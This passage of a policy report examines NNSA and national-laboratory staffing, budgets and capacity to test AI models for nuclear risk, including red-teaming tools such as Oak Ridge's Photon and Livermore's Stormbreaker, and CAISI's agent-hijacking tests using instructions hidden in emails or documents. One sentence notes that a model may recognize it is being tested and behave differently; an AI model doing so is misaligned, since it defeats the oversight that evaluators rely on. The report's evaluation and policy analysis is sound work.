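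The table compares NNSA's plans with its later staffing figures, which come from the Department of Energy's *Federal Salaries and Expenses FY 2026 Congressional Request* (2025) and *Federal Salaries and Expenses FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Staffing is given in full-time equivalents, so a person who leaves halfway through the year counts as half. The figures exclude Naval Reactors staff and the agents who transport warheads.

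| Fiscal year | Planned or requested | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 1,892 |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 1,967 |
| 2026 | 2,003 | 1,846 |
| 2027 | 1,992 | – |

The FY2026 estimate is 157 positions below the request. The dismissals and resignations of early 2025 would account for nearly all of that gap, but Congress also gave NNSA $30 million less for salaries and expenses than the president requested. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that the FY2026 estimates count available positions, some of which may be vacant, so the real shortfall may be larger.

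NNSA accounted for a small part of the department's 3,050 losses, about 5 percent even if it lost 157 people. According to GAO, the office that cleans up old weapons sites lost 409 employees in FY2025, three-quarters of them through deferred resignation.

The people who stayed at NNSA had less money for travel and training. Travel spending from the salaries account fell from $15.2 million in FY2024 to $7.9 million in FY2025, and training spending fell from $4.7 million to $1.8 million. The travel cut matters for nonproliferation because much of the work is abroad. Travel spending had nearly recovered by FY2026, but training spending had not.

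On October 20, 2025, during the government shutdown, NNSA furloughed 1,400 federal employees and kept nearly 400 at work, Fortune (2025) reported. Thousands of contractor employees also kept working. The furlough was temporary, so these 1,400 people should not be counted among the year's losses, but while it lasted, most of the officials who direct the laboratories' work were off work.

### The nonproliferation office

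The Senate energy and water appropriations subcommittee discussed the cuts to nonproliferation staff on April 29, 2026. *Senator Murray Presses Administration Officials on Trump Pitch to Bloat War Budget*, from the Office of Senator Patty Murray, reports that Murray, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the nonproliferation office had laid off staff in 2025. She blamed that year's continuing resolution and the president's FY2026 request. She asked Matthew Napoli, who runs the office, whether staffing had returned to its previous level. He replied that he was evaluating future needs and continuing to hire.

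The exchange suggests that the office had not recovered, since Napoli could have said yes if it had. Neither gave a number. Murray's account is hard to reconcile with NNSA's list of 27 dismissals, which includes nobody from the nonproliferation office, but she may have meant later cuts, resignations, or layoffs at contractors.

NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, told Murray that he wanted to hire about 100 federal employees across the agency. The FY2027 request would pay for 146 more positions than in FY2026, but few of these seem likely to involve nonproliferation. The Department of Energy assigns 136 to "nuclear modernization," which means warheads and the factories that make them, and the other ten appear to be attachés at US embassies.

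Hiring will be slow in any case. The Federation of American Scientists expects few of the department's best former employees to return, and some of the department's recent job postings have stayed open for months. Williams also told Congress that 16.6 percent of NNSA's federal staff would be eligible to retire by the end of FY2026. That is roughly 300 people, about twice as many as the agency lost in early 2025.

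### Did the laboratories lose people too?

The department's chief spokesman, Ben Dietderich, said in 2025 that the nuclear laboratories and weapons plants were exempt from the cuts because contractors operate them, according to WLS-AM. The laboratories had been hiring heavily for the warhead programs. In 2023, 60 percent of their workforce had worked there for five years or less, Taipei Times (2025) reported. Many of those employees do not need a decade of training, but the figure suggests that the laboratories lack experience more than staff.

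An exemption from federal dismissals does not protect laboratory scientists whose programs lose funding. There is no public count of laboratory employees who work on nonproliferation, so the best available substitute is the Department of Energy's budget for each site. The table compares the budgets of three laboratories in millions of dollars.

| Laboratory and work | FY2025 enacted | FY2027 request | Change |
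|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore, material security | 21.5 | 14.8 | −31% |
| Livermore, counterterrorism | 99.6 | 127.4 | +28% |
| Los Alamos, material security | 42.2 | 29.2 | −31% |
| Los Alamos, counterterrorism | 90.5 | 115.5 | +28% |
| Pacific Northwest, material security | 151.8 | 129.4 | −15% |
| Pacific Northwest, counterterrorism | 11.7 | 14.3 | +22% |

At Livermore and Los Alamos, counterterrorism would gain $52.7 million, more than twice what material security would lose. A specialist whose project ended might well find work in counterterrorism at the same laboratory. Pacific Northwest would lose $22.4 million for material security and gain only $2.6 million for counterterrorism, so its staff have more reason to worry. Some of this money buys equipment, so a budget cut need not cause an equal loss of jobs.

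### How many experts have moved to AI?

The Energy Department often describes the Genesis Mission as drawing on about 40,000 people. That number includes all of the department's scientists, engineers and technical staff, whether or not they have worked on the mission, so it doesn't measure how many have changed jobs.

Spending gives a rough upper limit on how many people work on AI in nonproliferation. The department requested $52.4 million for AI across the whole nonproliferation account in FY2027, which would pay for about 130 full-time people if a laboratory scientist costs $400,000 a year, including overhead. The true number must be lower, because the money also buys computing and software. The increase over FY2026 would pay for only two people. Many of these people also use AI to do their old work, such as interpreting seismic recordings, so nonproliferation has not lost them.

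Evidence of departures to AI companies is thin. Williams blames "intense competition from the private sector" for some of NNSA's difficulty in hiring and keeping people, but he does not mention AI companies. The specialists' work testing OpenAI's o1 model is also weak evidence, because it was a single project and does not show that any of them left a laboratory to do it. NNSA's federal employees also leave for the laboratories, which often pay more, and these moves hurt the agency but keep the expertise in the country.

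The clearest link between AI and job cuts at NNSA is a prediction by its chief information officer, James Wolff. He said AI would probably let the agency reduce the number of people supporting its mission, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*. "Nobody wants to hear that, but I will absolutely do that," he added. Wolff manages information technology, so he may have meant support staff rather than weapons physicists. The Energy Department says AI already takes the place of a large team of programmers in some NNSA emergency operations, but that sounds more like avoided hiring than layoffs. Greg Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer, has told FedScoop that he had yet to see AI fully replace anyone.

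### Two jobs for the same expert

AI could still take up experts' time without eliminating any jobs. Suppose ten specialists spend three weeks testing each new model, and six models a year need testing. That is 180 weeks of work a year, or about four people working full-time. If 200 people had the right knowledge, the testing would take 2 percent of their time and hardly matter, but if only 20 did, it would take a fifth. The size of the problem depends almost entirely on the number of specialists and the hours they spend, and NNSA has published neither.

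The laboratories already share experts among several jobs. NNSA's nuclear forensics responders, for example, come from a roster of laboratory specialists that the Department of Energy wants to expand in FY2027. Such arrangements work well until two jobs become urgent at once. A weapons designer might have to choose between assessing a new AI model and taking part in an emergency exercise, and a company waiting to release its model could press harder for the designer's time.

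AI work could also keep experts whom the laboratories would otherwise lose. One of the department's FY2027 priorities is to "develop and retain experts" in nuclear science who can evaluate frontier models. People whose programs have lost funding could stay on to do this work. Designers near retirement could too, because judging a model's answers is desk work that can be done part-time. The plan is sensible, but the department has not said how many experts it aims to train or keep, so Congress can't easily tell whether it has worked.

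Retaining experts can help almost immediately, but training new ones takes time. Someone hired in January 2027 who needed 18 months for clearance and training would start useful work in the middle of 2028. Until then, every additional hour of AI testing has to come from people who are already qualified. Unless they would have left their old jobs anyway, this takes time away from nonproliferation work, even when the AI program pays for every hour.

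Testing chatbots keeps the knowledge of Nuclear Threat Science's bomb specialists in use, but a centrifuge specialist who spends a year testing them gets no practice with centrifuges.

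## How much AI safety capacity does this add?

The laboratories add a modest amount of AI safety capacity. Their most distinctive contribution is judging whether a model's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon, which few other people have the knowledge and clearances to do. Livermore and Oak Ridge also have useful tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems. But more than three-quarters of the Energy Department's AI money goes to other work, and the department is promoting the technology its own specialists are supposed to test.

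### Sorting the work by purpose

The Department of Energy has no budget line for AI safety. The table matches four kinds of AI work with the lines in the department's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* that are most likely to contain them. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Kind of work | Budget line that contains it | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for weapons risk | AI in the nonproliferation account | 51.5 | 52.4 |
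| Making AI reliable or controllable | AI in the Office of Science's computing research | 117.0 | 119.5 |
| Securing AI systems and data | AI in the energy cybersecurity office | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| Using AI for other missions | All other AI lines | 694.9 | 1,779.3 |

The first three rows come to $194.0 million for FY2026, or 22 percent of the department's AI money. That is a rough ceiling on AI safety spending, and the true figure must be far lower, because each of the three lines also pays for other things. The nonproliferation line includes AI that looks for foreign weapons programs. The computing research line covers mathematics, software, new hardware and robotics, and "methods to benchmark, verify, and validate emerging AI capabilities" are only one item on its list. The department does not publish the safety share of any of them. (A little safety work may also sit in other lines, since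 the weapons program has to check its own AI tools.)

The FY2027 ceiling is slightly lower, at $189.7 million. That would be 10 percent of the department's AI request, or 25 percent excluding the $1.2 billion for a new AI office that both chambers of Congress have rejected.

Securing AI is the only one of the three with a falling budget. The Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) had $33.5 million for AI in FY2025, and its FY2027 request is $17.8 million, 47 percent lower. According to the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, CESER's main AI program, AI-FORTS, uses AI to defend the power grid against hackers, studies how attackers use AI, and secures the AI systems that energy companies rely on. Using AI to defend the grid is ordinary cybersecurity with better tools, so only part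 of the $17.8 million would go to AI safety.

The Department of Energy says NNSA's Nonproliferation and Arms Control program plans to protect American AI technology from foreign competitors and would-be proliferators, and to strengthen the laboratories' ability to help write export controls on semiconductors. The program's FY2027 budget request totals $214.5 million, but the department doesn't say how much of that is for the AI and chip work. The export-control work may matter more for AI risk than its low visibility in the budget suggests, because controls on chips affect who can train a powerful model.

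The Genesis Mission belongs almost entirely in the last row. Livermore leads ten of the first Genesis projects and takes part in 19 others, according to Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the laboratory. The subjects the group lists include laser experiments, fusion targets, new materials and quantum technology, but not AI safety. Livermore has not published how much money each project will get.

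### What the laboratories have built

In July 2026 CESER and Livermore released Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and AI agents that work with power systems. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains why ordinary benchmarks are not enough. A benchmark gives different models the same fixed set of problems, so only the model varies. An agent's behavior on a real network also depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and the state of the network.

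Stormbreaker tests AI agents in two ways. In "configuration transfer," a tester changes one or more components of the setup and measures the effect. For example, a tester might give the agent permission to operate switches while keeping the model and the network the same. In "limit discovery," the tester makes a scenario harder until the model fails. Utilities can use the results to decide what to let an agent do, and the same tests can show how useful a model would be to an attacker.

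The testbed extends an earlier one called Mjölnir. *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026) reported in April that CESER and Livermore had introduced a system, presumably Mjölnir, for evaluating the security and reliability of AI models in the energy sector. If so, Livermore added the ability to test language models and agents within about three months, which is fast for a weapons laboratory.

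The Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory examines hardware, data suppliers and human procedures as well as models, according to the laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* reports that the center's Photon software can send AI models 60,000 prompts an hour to try to elicit forbidden behavior, and that it has kept 1,920 of the Frontier supercomputer's processors busy more than 95 percent of the time.

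Few outside groups could match that scale, which is most useful when a program can grade the answers. A nuclear specialist who spent one minute on each answer would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to grade an hour's output. And because Frontier is used for open research, nobody could use it to grade answers against classified information. Photon can quickly test whether a model's refusals are easy to get around, but it does little about the shortage of people who can tell whether the resulting answer is dangerous.

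Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's more basic research covers machine learning for what it calls "high regret" applications, where a wrong decision could injure people or cost a great deal. The laboratory wants "rigorous guarantees" that such systems will be robust, and it presented papers on model failure and robustness at a leading machine learning conference in 2024. Bhavya Kailkhura leads its work on safe and responsible AI. Livermore's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery* describes this work as part of the laboratory's frontier AI research. A mathematical guarantee usually covers a precisely defined set of changes to the input, such as small changes to the pixels of a photograph. The set of all the ways someone could reword a question about centrifuges is much harder to define.

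Other laboratories work on narrower problems. Argonne National Laboratory's *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications* describes a framework the laboratory developed to protect scientific language models from inputs crafted to manipulate them. Sandia's study of how people overlook a good model's mistakes and Pacific Northwest's work on explaining isotope identifications also count as safety research because they help people notice when AI is wrong.

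Accuracy tests are a borderline case of safety work. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether models could speed up research. Researchers asked them to identify medical isotopes that Oak Ridge's research reactor could produce, and to rank the isotopes by difficulty and economic value. A wrong ranking would waste some time but would hardly be dangerous. The same kind of test would be safety work if the model were writing a procedure for handling plutonium.

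The published work is better evidence of the labs' capacity to find failures in AI systems than of what they have found. Livermore and Oak Ridge describe fast, flexible ways of finding failures, but their announcements of Stormbreaker and Photon do not report how often any particular model failed. An outsider can conclude that the tools exist and run at scale, but cannot tell much about which AI systems are safer because of them.

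### Does certifying warheads prepare anyone to certify AI?

The laboratories have classified buildings, very large computers and staff who already hold clearances. Since the mid-1990s, the directors of the weapons laboratories have also had to judge every year, without exploding a warhead, whether the weapons would work. Advocates of a larger role for the laboratories can reasonably argue that people with this experience should be good at judging AI.

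The method is more precise than "expert judgment" suggests. For each thing that must go right inside a warhead, scientists estimate a margin, *M*, the gap between the expected performance and the minimum needed. They also estimate the uncertainty, *U*, in that margin. They want the ratio *M*/*U* to be comfortably above 1. Suppose a part must deliver at least 100 units of energy and simulations predict 130, give or take 15. The margin is 30 and the ratio is 2. If aging cut the prediction to 110, the ratio would fall to about 0.7, and the laboratory would have to repair the part, replace it, or reduce the uncertainty.

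This works because physicists have good equations for much of what happens in a warhead and can check their simulations against the results of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests. AI testers can run a model millions of times, but they have no theory that predicts from its billions of parameters how it will respond to a prompt nobody has tried. The weapons laboratories' skill at relying on theory when they cannot test is therefore less useful for AI.

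An AI model's margin is also hard to define. A warhead has to work across a specified range of temperatures, shocks and ages. Nobody can write a similar specification for everything a person might type, and someone who wants forbidden help will search for a wording that works. A model can do well on average and still have no margin against that person. Unlike a warhead, it may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

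A warhead design stays in service for decades, while AI developers replace their models every few months, so an annual review of an AI model would often cover one its developer had already replaced. Los Alamos researchers have warned that AI is advancing too quickly for a defense system designed around predictable progress, according to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*.

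Some of the tradition carries over, especially the habits of stating uncertainty and inviting criticism. Livermore and Los Alamos scientists review each other's warhead work, and federal law requires each weapons laboratory to have a red team challenge its annual assessment. Limit discovery in Stormbreaker also comes close to measuring a margin, since a tester who knows where an agent fails can tell how far normal operating conditions are from that point.

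Some AI researchers also draw on nuclear engineering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on the real-time performance of digital computers. That guidance is for reactors rather than warheads, and it covers a requirement that engineers can define and measure. The laboratories' methods should transfer best to AI with a similarly narrow job, such as a model that replaces one slow step in a physics simulation, but they are a much weaker basis for certifying a general-purpose chatbot.

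### How much of AI risk is nuclear?

Nuclear misuse is a small part of what AI safety researchers worry about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on auditing models for hidden objectives, removing dangerous knowledge from them, and marking their output so that others can recognize it. None of this work requires nuclear secrets, nor does most research on cyberattacks, fraud and models that act against their users' instructions. A laboratory that tested every new model for nuclear risk would learn very little about these other dangers.

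The laboratories also work outside the nuclear field. In 2024 Los Alamos agreed with OpenAI to study what the company's models could do in bioscience, and it set up an AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group. Biology may suit the laboratories' skills better than it first appears, because a dangerous biology experiment needs less rare material than a bomb. But the OpenAI partnership was supposed to support Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked, and the Commerce Department's center now coordinates most government testing for biological risk.

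Bahrad Sokhansanj, a research scholar at LawAI who used to work at Livermore, told Scientific American that faster science could produce dangerous results as well as useful ones, including research that effectively explains how to make a biological weapon. He suggested that the Energy Department spend some Genesis resources on countermeasures, and on cybersecurity to keep discoveries from leaking.

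The proposal is sensible, partly because it does not depend on predicting which models will help terrorists. Better detection of new pathogens is useful whether they come from AI, an ordinary laboratory or nature. Sokhansanj did not suggest an amount, but 6 percent of the $293 million Genesis competition announced in March 2026 would roughly equal CESER's entire FY2027 request for AI. The department could therefore do a lot for safety without giving up much of the mission, although some projects on grid security or biotechnology may already help with safety.

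### Testing AI while promoting it

The Energy Department has publicly committed itself to AI's success. Angry Planet's *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a post from the department's official account: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and the UNITED STATES WILL WIN." According to NNSA, its administrator, Brandon Williams, described the agency's first step under Genesis as a way to carry out a White House vision "for America to lead in every aspect of AI." In a set of Livermore slides, *A National Security AI Platform Driving accelerated science with AI*, Bremer said that "we are in a race" with China and that NNSA had "mutually beneficial partnerships" with leading AI companies.

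Those companies also supply the department with tools and computing that it values at $2.5 billion. If NNSA's specialists found a serious nuclear risk in a model from one of these companies, the department would have to decide whether to press for delaying the release of a product that its own scientists were waiting for, from a partner whose help it had advertised. There is no public evidence that anyone has softened a finding for this reason, but because the findings are secret, there probably wouldn't be any even if it had happened.

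The conflict of interest matters less for reliability, because a laboratory that depends on an AI tool wants to know whether it works. It also matters less for NNSA's threat assessments, which come from counterterrorism programs whose staff have little reason to protect an AI company. The danger is greater at senior levels, where the same officials are responsible for both the partnerships and the warnings.

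Congress has dealt with this kind of conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear laboratories after the Second World War, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress split it up, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the laboratories to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Giving the department power over which AI models companies may release would again make one agency both promote and regulate a technology.

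### What secrecy costs

NNSA has good reasons to keep its nuclear questions and answers secret. A proliferator could learn which model to use even from a list of those that did badly in the tests. But NNSA has published so little that nobody outside government can tell whether the testing is thorough.

An agency can publish much more when the subject allows it, as the Commerce Department's center, CAISI, has done. Its 21-page assessment of GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, includes tests of whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document. CAISI used 31 publicly known attacks and four malicious tasks. For each model, task and hiding place, it chose the attack that succeeded most often on one set of examples, then measured that attack's success rate on another set. Anthropic's account of its nuclear classifier does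 not mention this precaution.

Without revealing anything about how to build a bomb, NNSA could publish the number of models it tested each year, how long each test took, and whether it tested versions without safety training. It could also publish, perhaps after a delay, how many problems developers had fixed. Congress would then have some basis, which the current budget documents do not provide, for deciding whether Nuclear Threat Science needs more money for AI.

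### Oversight at Livermore

Tri-Valley CAREs has a different worry about secrecy, which is that AI will help Livermore do weapons work faster while the public's ability to review that work stays the same or gets worse. Outsiders now rely on safety analyses, environmental documents and meeting minutes. If more decisions depend on classified data and a company's private software, outsiders will learn less from those documents.

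Tri-Valley CAREs gives examples of what could go wrong. An AI tool might summarize a safety requirement incorrectly or rely on an outdated record, which could leave workers with the wrong protective equipment. A program that schedules experiments for speed might overlook maintenance, staffing or another hazardous job in the same building. In an emergency, an AI tool might underestimate a release of radioactive material. The group wants Livermore to disclose each Genesis project's funding, location and connection to weapons work. It also wants clear rules on when staff may use AI, independent checks of the results, and someone accountable when an AI recommendation is wrong.

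Livermore resident Felicia Ziomek made a similar case in her *Letter to the Editor* to a local newspaper. She asked for independent safety reviews of every high-risk decision and warned that AI cannot understand the real conditions inside an aging nuclear facility.

Officials agree with some of this in general terms. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate* says that "speed matters but trust, accuracy and human oversight remain essential." Tri-Valley CAREs acknowledges such commitments from the department and the laboratory but objects that the commitments are not specific. Livermore, Los Alamos and the department's headquarters did not respond when Scientific American asked them about Genesis.

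The group opposes much of Livermore's weapons work on principle, so more disclosure would probably not satisfy it, but its requests are reasonable. Scientists who attach an uncertainty to every important number in a warhead assessment cannot easily call it impractical to do the same for an AI tool in a plutonium building. If the laboratories want outsiders to trust them to test other people's AI, the best evidence they could offer is how they check their own.

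### Who should test advanced AI?

Members of Congress have several times proposed a larger role for the Energy Department. A 2023 bill, the TEST AI Act, would have directed the department and NIST to build testbeds together. The *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023) from Senator Luján's office described the department as the only federal agency with the computing and data to build and test advanced AI. A 2024 Senate bill for the FASST program would have required the department to evaluate AI risks. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended.

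Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, made the most ambitious proposal on September 29, 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the secretary of energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers would have to take part and could not put an advanced model on the market until it met the program's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The program would also collect data on how likely AI incidents are, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported.

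The secretary would have 90 days to start the program, and companies that broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Compulsory testing would fix the main weakness of the present system, which is that developers can decline to be tested. But the deadline looks unrealistic for testing models for nuclear risks, given how long it takes to clear and train new specialists. The bill also identifies advanced models by the amount of computing used to train them, so it could miss a dangerous model trained with less.

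The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is very unlikely to pass in its present form. As of June 2026, the Senate had taken no action on it since referring it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. AIP's page on the bill listed one cosponsor in November 2025. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

CAISI already does much of what the bill's supporters want and can call on the laboratories' specialists, but its testing is voluntary. Leaving the job with CAISI seems better than moving it all to the Energy Department, because CAISI can publish the results of unclassified tests and does not run the Genesis Mission. CAISI is not completely independent, however, since its parent agency, NIST, joined Genesis in August 2026 through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, according to NIST (2026). A future commerce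 secretary could also end CAISI's agreements with companies. A law that made testing compulsory and left CAISI in charge would keep most of the advantages of both approaches.

President Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force," on October 4, 2026. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will lead the force, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says it is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

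Neither task force leader's agency designs nuclear weapons or runs a national laboratory. To find out whether a new model could help someone build a nuclear bomb, the task force would have to ask the same small group of specialists at NNSA and the laboratories that everyone else asks.
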